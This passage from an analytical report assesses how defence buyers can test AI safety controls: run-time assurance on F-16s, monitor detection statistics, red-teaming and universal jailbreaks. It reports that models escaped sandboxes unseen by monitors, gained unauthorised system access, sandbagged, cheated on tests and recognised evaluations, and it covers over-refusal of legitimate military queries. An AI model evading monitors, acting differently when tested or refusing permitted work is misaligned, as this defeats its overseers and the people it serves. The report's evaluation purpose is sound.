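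The study took both cases through five episodes of the Software Acquisition Pathway's planning phase: data rights, testing, cybersecurity, support over the system's life, and human oversight. For each episode, it rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent. Guidance counted as explicit only if it contained a direct mandate, a named role, a decision trigger or specific required content.

For the targeting tool, Lugo and Davis rated testing as explicit and the other four episodes as partial. The explicit rating depended on the CDAO's advisory guidance, without which a program office could fall back on tests designed for software that always gives the same answer. They counted supplementary guidance as part of the rules, which is generous to DoD because a busy office can overlook a document it has no duty to follow. The rating covers testing of the AI system as a whole, so it does not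 show that the guidance on testing controls is equally clear.

The pathway only partly addresses human oversight because it does not require an oversight plan or a specific review of oversight. The program manager is subject to DoD's responsible AI policy, but the pathway's instruction has no fixed step to verify, before development begins, that the design will let an operator override or disengage the tool. Ordinary software checks were generally sufficient for the flight planner because its users can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather figures.

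The oversight rating may be somewhat harsh for this case. Lugo and Davis's table of governing documents leaves out Directive 3000.09. The directive's requirements for testing and operator training would probably apply because the tool sends recommendations to a weapon system. The criticism is more convincing for the planning agent, which the directive does not cover.

One analyst with experience of defence acquisition made all the ratings, so it is unknown whether another expert would have agreed. The study also stops at the end of planning. It can show that a written rule is vague, but program offices might still write thorough oversight plans under vague rules or ignore clear ones.

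### Whether the guidance carries over to AI agents

DoD is already building the kind of system that its guidance covers least. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. In its announcement, DoD promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked whether existing test methods could fulfil such a promise.

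Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents, mostly from defence ministries, test agencies and research bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and extracted 240 test and evaluation practices. A practice counted only if the source described what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They then identified what each method assumes about the system under test, and compared the results with seven properties of agents, such as lasting memory and the ability to delegate tasks. This produced eight assumptions in four groups, and agents weaken all eight.

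| Group | What test methods assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent composes new sequences of actions as it works |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses what to read while it runs |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems are fixed before deployment | Users or the agent can add tools and other agents later |
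| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Early differences carry through every later step |
| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Memory changes the agent's behaviour without any software update |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass each other free text that no specification defines |
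| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | The agent does more, faster, and delegates some of it |

The review by Richard and colleagues illustrates the first assumption with an agent that proposes two changes to a force. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A standard method would class both as "unit reassignments" and test one of them. If testers planted only the harmless kind, they would not learn whether a monitor catches the dangerous one.

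The assumption that repeated trials are independent affects the detection rate a tester can claim from a control test. If a monitor catches all 60 planted faults, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its detection rate is above 95 per cent, but only if the 60 results are independent. Suppose instead that the faults came from 12 long runs with five faults in each, and that the monitor always catches either all the faults in a run or none. The tester then has only 12 independent results and, at the same confidence level, can claim only a detection rate above about 78 per cent.

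Memory can change an agent's behaviour while its software version stays the same, so a rule that requires retesting after an update would not apply. For example, an agent that keeps a picture of nearby ships from one watch to the next also passes on its own guesses, without marking them as guesses. DoD's advice to keep measuring performance in service would help, but Richard and colleagues found that current practice is better at monitoring a system's data than its behaviour.

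Testing the parts separately can also mislead. The review cites an experiment in which two models each complied with fewer than 3 per cent of harmful requests when attacked alone. An attacker who combined them got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time. The experiment did not test a military system, but it is a good reason to red-team agents together, even if each has passed its own tests.

Richard and colleagues set out ten narrower claims that testers might support with evidence, such as that an agent is fit for one limited role, or that a known error can be traced to its source. The claim closest to a control test is that software checks each high-consequence action against a written rule before the action takes effect. For example, the planning agent's monitor could block any order that sends a convoy across a closed border, and testers could try many such orders. A rule against "plans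 that misread the commander's intent" would be much harder to write or test.

Many of the methods behind these claims are recent research proposals that nobody has validated in military command. The review also sets no pass marks. It covers whether testers can measure a behaviour and leaves the acceptable level to the authority that fields the system. According to its conclusion, a main unsolved problem is how much an agent's behaviour must change before somebody should retest, roll back or withdraw the agent.

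The evidence has other limits. Richard and colleagues reasoned from descriptions of agents and test methods, and did not run any tests of their own. They chose interviewees through personal contacts. Classified programs or testers' unwritten, informal practices may already have filled some of the gaps.

The review covers the UK mainly through its published test practices and its definition of test and evaluation. In a 2026 publication, the UK Ministry of Defence defined test and evaluation as the disciplined gathering and analysis of evidence about how systems behave. Its purpose is to learn how a system works, improve it and give assurance that it is safe and suits its intended use. The definition is broad enough to include tests of a monitor or a shutdown command, but it does not separately require them. The firmer UK duties are still those in JSP 936.

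Richard and colleagues assessed ways to repair the first three groups of assumptions but not supervisability, the group that concerns human control. They explain that the evidence would have to come from experiments with people, which their collection of test practices does not include, and that nobody can judge whether an operator relies on an agent to the right degree until testers have measured how the agent normally behaves. So the review offers no tested way to show that the approving officer is an effective control. It warns against using the approval rate as evidence, because officers approve more plans when the agent improves and also when they stop reading carefully. Testers should record which recommendations officers reject, and why.

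## Mathematical proof and flight test of automatic safety overrides

Engineers can sometimes prove that an automatic override will keep a vehicle inside a stated limit. For most other AI safety controls, testers can only estimate how often the control works. The proof for an override depends on assumptions about the vehicle, which testers check in flight. Two US flight programs have tested overrides on F-16 fighter jets, one with human pilots at the controls and one with AI.

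### How run-time assurance works

With run-time assurance, engineers have to prove the safety only of the simple system that takes over near a limit, not of the main controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe several versions. One of them repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The main controller proposes a command, for example to steepen a dive.
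2. The monitor calculates where the aircraft would be a moment later if it followed the command.
3. Starting from that point, the monitor simulates the backup controller's recovery, which might be a fixed pull-up.
4. If the simulated recovery stays inside the limit and ends in a condition that the aircraft can hold indefinitely, such as a level circle, the switch lets the command through.
5. Otherwise, the switch discards the command and the backup controller flies the recovery.

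The switch is safe if, from every state the monitor permits, the backup can keep the aircraft inside the limit from then on. Being inside the limit now is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, but no brakes could stop it in time, so the monitor has to act earlier.

If the condition holds, the proof is short. Suppose the aircraft starts in a state from which the backup can recover. At each step, it either follows a command that leads to another such state or follows a recovery path that the monitor has already checked. It therefore never reaches a state from which the backup cannot recover.

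This argument holds for any main controller, so engineers don't have to repeat the verification when somebody changes it, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. That is a big advantage for a buyer whose supplier updates its AI every few months. But run-time assurance can raise a system's cost and give attackers more to target, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would be enough.

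### The lowest safe pull-up

Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second (about 390 knots), so it loses 100 metres of height every second. The backup takes one second to roll the wings level and then pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give simplified equations for flight with the wings level. Height changes at a rate of V sin θ, and the angle of flight changes at a rate of (g/V)(n − cos θ). V is the speed, θ is the angle of flight, n is the strength of the pull and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing the first rate by the second and integrating from the dive angle γ to level flight gives the height that the jet loses in the pull-up:

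height lost = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

With these numbers, the jet loses 134 metres in the pull-up and 100 metres during the one-second delay. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the jet can lose another 10 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore start the recovery no lower than 244 metres above the ground.

This figure is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Lowest safe height to start |
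|---|---|
| None | 244 m |
| The jet can pull only 4 g | 288 m |
| The terrain map shows the ground 50 m too low | 294 m |
| The roll takes two seconds | 344 m |
| The dive is at 60 degrees | 671 m |

The monitor can measure the dive angle and adjust for it, but it may not detect the other changes. If it assumed a 5 g pull and the jet could manage only 4 g, perhaps because of a heavy load, the jet would hit the ground despite the proof, which holds only for an aircraft that can pull 5 g.

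Engineers can extend the proof to cover a range of conditions, such as any pull between 4 g and 5 g. The monitor must then start every recovery at 288 metres, which is 44 metres earlier than necessary for a jet that performs as designed. This caution can cause trouble because pilots object to an override that takes over too soon.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

In 2014, when the US Air Force was about to fit its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported an Air Force estimate that flying into the ground caused 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities. The system predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the autopilot takes over from the main controller, a human pilot, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

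The project's manager at NASA, Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, listed the design criteria in order of priority. Hobbs and colleagues give examples of the detailed requirements under each:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling or if a subsystem that it relies on has failed. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery.
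2. **Do not impede the pilot.** The system must not start a recovery during a landing. The pilot can turn it off, or choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying.
3. **Prevent collisions.** The system must start a recovery when the predicted path, with its buffer, meets the terrain.

The system's purpose comes last in the order of priorities because the system can't protect pilots who turn it off. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reported that earlier warning systems had gone off so often that pilots learned to ignore them. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to turn the new system off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the order of priorities was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system.

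The designers therefore needed to define "too early". In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and triggered a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, researchers decided that an activation would not count as a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. In the example dive, the aircraft descends 150 metres in 1.5 seconds, so a recovery that started between 234 and 384 metres would clear the ground without being a nuisance.

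#### Test design

Skoog's test plan called for flights from May 2009 to March 2010. Its first objective was to measure how much the navigation system, the terrain map and the autopilot each contributed to the total error. The other two were to check that recoveries stayed within pilots' physical limits and to evaluate the system and its effect on missions in realistic flying. The plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives of up to 90 degrees, and upright and inverted flight.

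Test crews had to reduce their safety margin gradually. They simulated every run first, then flew the initial runs with a margin of at least four seconds before a recovery would be too late. For runs that imitated real accidents, they reduced this margin to three seconds, then two, then 1.5. They stopped sooner if they reached their own comfort threshold, and a control room on the ground could call off any run. Since the plan allowed no run below 1.5 seconds, evidence on later recoveries would have to come mainly from simulation.

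The U.S. Air Force reported more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours, or about one every five minutes. Crews presumably triggered most of them deliberately, which makes the flights a test of the control as well as of the aircraft. The flights followed 22 years of development on an experimental F-16. According to Skoog, more than 40 pilots took part in that development, and the aircraft made over 2,500 automatic recoveries.

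#### Unwanted activations and saves

There is less evidence on unwanted activations. A member of Lockheed's design team said that on the final test flight the jet flew low enough to kick up dirt from the desert floor, with "no nuisance activations". This is a designer's account of one flight, so it cannot establish a false alarm rate. Even if crews had seen no unwanted activations in all 141 hours, they could have ruled out only rates above about one in 47 hours, with 95 per cent confidence. A fleet of several hundred jets flies far more than 47 hours in a week. Researchers have still not settled how to design a system that avoids nuisance activations. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, judged that earlier studies had not addressed the problem sufficiently.

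The system's first recorded save came during development in 1995, when, according to Skoog, it prevented the loss of the experimental F-16. The best-documented save in service took place over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The system pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation* (Kamlet, 2018) reports that more than five F-16 pilots had credited the system with saving their lives by July 2018.

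The 2016 case is convincing because an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up. But a count of saves leaves out any occasions when the system should have acted and did not, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate. The U.S. Air Force also continued to change the system after fielding it. It describes a test squadron's work on fixes and on a version that also prevents mid-air collisions.

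### The X-62A VISTA

The X-62A VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft) is a modified two-seat F-16 that AI software can fly. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used it to test AI agents in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program. The agents first controlled the aircraft in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The program made 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, DefenseScoop (2024) reported.

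Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*), an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's safety trip system, a set of automatic limits, with allowing engineers to update an AI agent and fly it again within hours. This speed is the practical benefit of a safety system that does not depend on the main controller. It applies only to changes in the main controller, and engineers who changed the limits or the backup would have to verify those again.

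Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently. Kohler reports that they did not have to use the safety switch "at any point during the dogfights", in which the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That statement does not cover the other test flights or the automatic limits, which may have activated. In May 2024, the Secretary of the Air Force rode in the front seat during a simulated fight, and FlightGlobal reported that neither occupant touched the flight controls.

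Flights without interventions, like other ordinary trials, reveal little about the override. F-16 crews learned much more about theirs by diving at the ground 1,600 times. Mathematical proof also cannot cover the X-62A's final backup, because that backup is a person.

The most recent results have the same limitation. In April 2026, an AI agent used infrared sensor data to intercept a live target 27 times over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Parallel tests put a third-party developer's agent on the aircraft and tried "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. The official account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not report how often the rules took effect or whether a safety pilot intervened.

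DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI was also flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. Engineers added the AI without changing the jet's core software, which should make it easier to show that the original flight controls still work.

### A proved override in flight

The X-62A has also carried an override with a mathematical proof. Singletary and colleagues tested it in September 2024 at 14 test points over five flights. They call it Guardrails, but it is unrelated to the guardrails used on language models. The main controller was a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. Singletary heads a company that develops such systems.

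This override blends the pilot's and the backup's commands instead of switching between them. The jet follows (1 − λ) times the pilot's command plus λ times the backup's command. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup flies a level 180-degree turn. As long as the equations describe the jet accurately, this rule keeps it inside the limits whatever the pilot does.

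The override kept the jet between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push through both. It also kept the jet out of a forbidden zone while the pilot steered hard towards it for about 25 seconds. Singletary and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate, but also that the g-force on the pilot exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The override had kept the commanded g-force within the limit, but the jet's controls responded in a more complicated way than the equations assumed.

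A proof therefore covers a model of the physics and a stated limit. This model treated the jet as a single point in still air and left out changes in speed, although the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. An overshoot of a fraction of a g did no harm here, and the designers could remove it by setting the limit slightly lower, but they needed flight data to know how much lower.

The test flights also showed what the pilot experienced, which the proof did not cover. When the pilot pushed against the altitude limit, the jet bounced gently up and down as control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the override. The designers could have reduced the bouncing by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but they decided that the pilot's control mattered more. The override also began to act further above the floor than necessary.

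Because the proof makes no assumptions about the main controller, it would apply equally to an AI. The flight evidence applies less fully, since an AI might change its commands faster than a human can. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a forerunner of *Guardrails*, reports a simulation in which a neural network flew an X-62 behind a similar safety filter. The filter prevented violations after the researchers had tuned it.

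### Why the method does not transfer to language models

Singletary and colleagues write that their override needs equations for how the system moves, a function that is positive when the system is safe and negative when it is not, and a backup manoeuvre that leads to safety. The planning agent has none of these for most of the harm it could do.

No equation predicts what the agent will write next or how its orders will affect a battle, and no formula defines a harmful plan. An order to move a fuel convoy tonight could be sensible or disastrous depending on where the enemy is and what the commander intends. The agent also lacks a backup that is always safe, because even stopping all its orders could leave a brigade without fuel.

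The flight-test method also depends on physics. F-16 crews could start with four seconds to spare and work down to 1.5 because they could measure how close they were to disaster. A tester has no such measure of how close a plan is to being harmful, and changing a single place name could turn a good plan into a harmful one.

The method can work for the parts of a plan that have measurable limits. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends run-time assurance from avoiding collisions to checking whether a vehicle could still complete its mission if it followed a high-level command. The framework checks that the vehicle can reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

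The planning agent could have a similar rule that no order may leave a truck without enough fuel to reach a depot. Suppose a truck has fuel for 300 kilometres and the agent orders it to a village 180 kilometres away. The monitor can allow the order if the nearest depot to the village is 100 kilometres further on, but must block it if that depot is 150 kilometres further on, even though the truck could reach the village. The same condition applies to the diving jet, and it applies here however the language model produced the order. As with the jet, the proof depends on the inputs, which here are the map, the fuel gauge and the truck's fuel consumption.

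A plan could satisfy every such rule and still send the fuel to the wrong brigade. For harms that nobody can write as a limit, a buyer has to rely on detection rates that testers estimate from samples.

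## Measuring guardrails and monitors in the laboratory

Testers estimate how well a guardrail or monitor works by running the same tasks with and without it and comparing the results. A control that catches 95 per cent of violations in the laboratory can still raise about a hundred false alarms for every correct one in service. It may also catch far fewer violations by an enemy who has had time to study it.

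### The same tasks with and without the control

Suppose testers want to measure the planning agent's filter. They write 1,000 ordinary tasks and another 160 that tempt the agent to draft a forbidden order, for example a delivery whose shortest route crosses a closed border. With the filter off, the agent drafts a forbidden order in 100 of the tempting tasks and finds a lawful route in the other 60. The testers save every draft and then pass the same drafts through the filter. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

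| Measure | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden orders sent, of 100 drafted | 100 | 5 |
| Harmless plans blocked, of 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Median time to produce a plan | 40 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Sound plans delivered on time, of 1,000 ordinary tasks | 920 | 895 |

The filter's detection rate is 95 per cent and its false alarm rate is 1 per cent. A supplier could advertise that 97 per cent of the 160 tempting tasks ended safely, but in 60 of those tasks the filter had nothing to catch. Although the median delay is only three seconds, the headquarters lost 25 good plans because the filter blocked ten and delayed the other 15 until they were too late to use.

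Using the same saved drafts in each condition makes the comparison fair, because a language model given the same task twice may write two different plans. This doesn't work for a monitor that interrupts the agent midway, since the agent may then try something else. For such monitors, testers have to run each task live several times in each condition and compare the averages.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had models try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor watched the models' actions but did not read their written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded from AISI's tests that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening.

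A Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports on AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the US developer Anthropic, with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts the model carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

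The 45 per cent excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 per cent of the total. Including those runs, about 16 per cent ended in an undetected escape. The 16 per cent figure is relevant to somebody buying this model and monitor together, while 45 per cent is a better guide for somebody who might later put a more compliant model behind the same monitor. Neither figure is the monitor's miss rate, because some of the other attempts may have failed rather than been caught.

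### How far 95 catches out of 100 can be trusted

Another 100 violations would probably give a slightly different detection rate. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.95), n is the number of violations (100), and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The range runs from about 89 to 98 per cent, so the filter could miss between about two and 11 violations in 100. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable near 100 per cent. If the filter caught all 100 violations, that formula would give a range of zero width, wrongly implying that the test had proved the filter never fails.

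Ten blocked plans out of 1,000 give a range of about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent for the false alarm rate. More tests would narrow both ranges, and how narrow they need to be depends on the buyer's decision. The ranges account only for chance in sampling the test cases, not for violations unlike the ones tested.

### Rare violations and false alarms

In service, violations may be far rarer than in the experiment. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the agent's actions is harmful, and that the monitor has a 95 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false alarm rate. In a million actions, it would raise these alarms:

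| Kind of action | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, fewer than one in 100. In a laboratory test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless actions, the same monitor would raise 95 real alarms and one false one. A supplier could truthfully report that 99 per cent of its alarms were correct, but that figure depends on the mix of actions in the test and cannot predict the share of alarms that will be correct in service. Buyers should ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and apply their own estimate of how often harm occurs.

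For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500. A stricter threshold would help, but it would usually also miss more violations. Another option is to run a second check on everything the first one flags. If the second check has the same two rates and makes its mistakes independently, 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. Nearly half the alarms that reach reviewers would then be real, but the two checks together would miss five more violations than the first alone.

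Anthropic used a two-stage search of this kind on its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. To look for more, Anthropic ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts, which flagged 9.2 million (1.9 per cent) for signs of internet access. Claude, Anthropic's model, then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as serious.

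Most of the 9.2 million were probably not mistakes by the first scan, which was only meant to narrow the search. But finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that the search would find unknown ones. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16. An earlier, much smaller search had found three incidents and missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth.

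False alarm rates can also change with the difficulty of the task. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that monitors used to detect deliberate underperformance were less accurate on a more complex task. One possible reason it gives is that models make more honest mistakes on hard tasks, and monitors confuse these with intentional ones. A false alarm rate measured on routine fuel deliveries might therefore understate the rate for a difficult river crossing.

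It is harder to estimate how many violations a monitor misses in real records, because nobody has a complete list of the violations. To check a monitor that looks for cheating in tests, UK AISI researchers picked out examples of cheating by hand and counted how many the monitor caught. They still treat its count of cheating attempts as a minimum.

### Legitimate military requests refused

A trained refusal is a false alarm when the request was legitimate. Two published studies measured false alarms for military requests and reported very different results.

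*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 queries that US Army veterans had written without help from AI. The veterans chose realistic, common queries that a model might treat as unsafe. The refusal rate ranged from 25.8 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. In up to 21.3 per cent of cases, a model changed the subject or gave only a vague, general reply instead of refusing outright.

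*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. No model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions. Mistakes were a bigger problem, since average accuracy ranged from 81 to 95 per cent.

The choice of questions probably explains most of the gap. FitzGerald and colleagues looked for queries likely to be refused, while Johns and colleagues checked their questions by hand to avoid violence. DeepSeek R1, which both studies tested, refused 25.8 per cent of the veterans' queries but only 1.3 per cent of the doctrine questions. Picking A, B or C is also easier than writing an answer about how an attack works.

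So neither figure measures how often a model would refuse ordinary military requests. Refusals could range from almost none at a headquarters that mostly asks about fuel to a great many at one that studies terrorist tactics. A buyer can estimate the rate for its intended users by collecting a few hundred of their real requests, without selecting for difficulty, and counting how many the model refuses.

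FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military language models and has an interest in showing that general ones refuse too much. However, they also reported that one of their own models refused 96.7 per cent of the veterans' queries. Their scoring method deserves some caution too. A program looked for typical refusal phrases, and another language model then judged the replies that contained one. When the researchers tried the judging model alone, it marked many full answers as refusals, apparently because the violent content triggered its safety training. Three different judging models agreed with each other at least 98.6 per cent of the time, but they could share mistakes, and the researchers had not yet checked them against human labels.

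The study counted blank replies separately because they probably came from filters around the model rather than from the model's training. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank for 12.8 per cent of the veterans' queries and refused another 33.5 per cent. A buyer needs this distinction because a supplier can adjust a filter much more easily than retrain a model.

### Layers that miss the same violations

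Testers can calculate how many violations get past both the filter and the monitor if they know how strongly the two layers' misses are correlated. With a miss rate of p for each layer and a correlation of ρ between their misses, the joint miss rate is p² + ρp(1 − p). For layers that each miss 10 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between misses | Violations that get past both layers |
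|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the monitor still catches 90 per cent of all violations but only 45 per cent of those the filter misses. A buyer who multiplied the two miss rates would expect one violation in 100 to get past both controls, but the real figure is more than five times that.

To measure the correlation, testers have to run both layers on the same violations and record which ones each layer misses. A small joint test may not show whether the layers are independent. Out of 100 violations, both layers would miss about one if they were independent and five or six if their correlation were 0.5, so three shared misses would not clearly favour either possibility.

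In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that companies often build monitors from their own models, which makes two layers sharing a language model a practical risk. They propose that independent evaluators working inside a developer should test several claims about its monitors, including that they cover every place where agents run, would detect a rogue agent, and are trustworthy. A rule that blocks any order with a destination across the border would probably miss different violations from a language model that reads the order for its meaning, so the pair might be safer than two excellent language models.

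Layers that err independently raise more false alarms than layers that make the same mistakes. If either layer can block a plan and each wrongly blocks 1 per cent of acceptable plans, together they wrongly block almost 2 per cent when their errors are independent, but only 1 per cent when their errors are identical.

### Opponents who adapt

A fixed test set contains attacks written in advance, but an enemy can watch what the filter blocks and try something different. Suppose each new kind of attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past the filter. After 20 such attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The enemy can then repeat the successful attempt, and the filter may detect almost none of the repeats even though it still scores 95 per cent on the test set.

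The response to alarms therefore matters as well as the detection rate. If the headquarters cuts off the source after three blocked attempts, the enemy has only a 14 per cent chance of succeeding within those three tries. That assumes the enemy cannot start again from another source or practise on a copy of the system.

Fixed tests also become less reliable with reuse, because developers who see the results adjust the control until it passes, and it may then do well only on those examples. The CDAO advises testers to keep some data in reserve. Its *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* warns about the split between test data and training data that "you will almost certainly get it wrong the first time". The office's shared testing tools first covered models that classify images and detect objects in them, so they were not much help with language-model filters.

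To measure a monitor, testers may treat the agent itself as the opponent and simulate its misbehaviour, which means choosing when and how it misbehaves. If it attacks at obvious moments, the monitor's score will be too high. In a case study that UK AISI published in November 2026, this one choice could undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

#### Government red-teaming

Red-teaming tests safeguards against an opponent who adapts to them. It usually produces a list of failures and the effort it took to find them, rather than a detection rate. UK AISI's red-teamers look for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that gets a model to comply with many kinds of harmful request. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, UK AISI found one for every system it had tested.

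An expert needed ten minutes to get one leading model to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. This improvement would probably stop most casual users, but a foreign intelligence service can easily have an expert spend seven hours on the task.

The best results were also for biological misuse, which companies defend more heavily than most subjects. The same model was often much easier to attack on other subjects, so a military buyer worried about unlawful orders or leaked unit positions cannot assume that a model is as well protected against those. The buyer also cannot rely on choosing a more capable model, because differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

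A later test shows why a buyer should check which version the red team attacked. AISI's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. However, AISI could not verify the final configuration because of a problem with the version it received, according to The Decoder. The public evidence therefore covers safeguards that OpenAI has since replaced.

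A red team that finds nothing has shown only that those people found nothing in the time they had. Red-team results are most useful for comparing two versions of a control, with the same team, access and number of hours for each.

#### The CDAO's pilot in military medicine

DoD has tried red-teaming with a crowd of its own staff. In January 2025 it announced the end of a pilot on chatbots for military medicine, part of the CDAO's Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program. Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, ran the pilot with the Defense Health Agency and others, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. More than 200 clinical providers and healthcare analysts compared three language models, Fox reported in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. They found more than 800 vulnerabilities, according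 to MeriTalk.

That is about four findings per participant. The number does not measure how often the chatbots failed, because it depends on how many questions people asked and how hard they tried. It also can't be used to rank a fourth, untested model. The pilot's strength was its participants, since a nurse or doctor can recognise a dangerous answer about a drug dose that a software engineer would miss.

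DoD expected to use the pilot's results to create benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers and tools, and to shape its policy on generative AI, according to CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025). A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025) that the pilot complemented efforts to speed up adoption of generative AI. Benchmarks made from these findings would be a good start, but suppliers could tune their products to pass a fixed test set. DoD would need to repeat the exercise with new people and keep some of the findings secret.

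### Models that recognise tests

A test is meant to show how a system will behave in service, but many language models can now distinguish testing from service. In 96 per cent of runs in one AISI pre-deployment test, the pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's account of UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Other models can do this too. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mix of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The experiment did not measure how often models think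 about whether they are being tested when nobody asks.

#### What a clean result is worth

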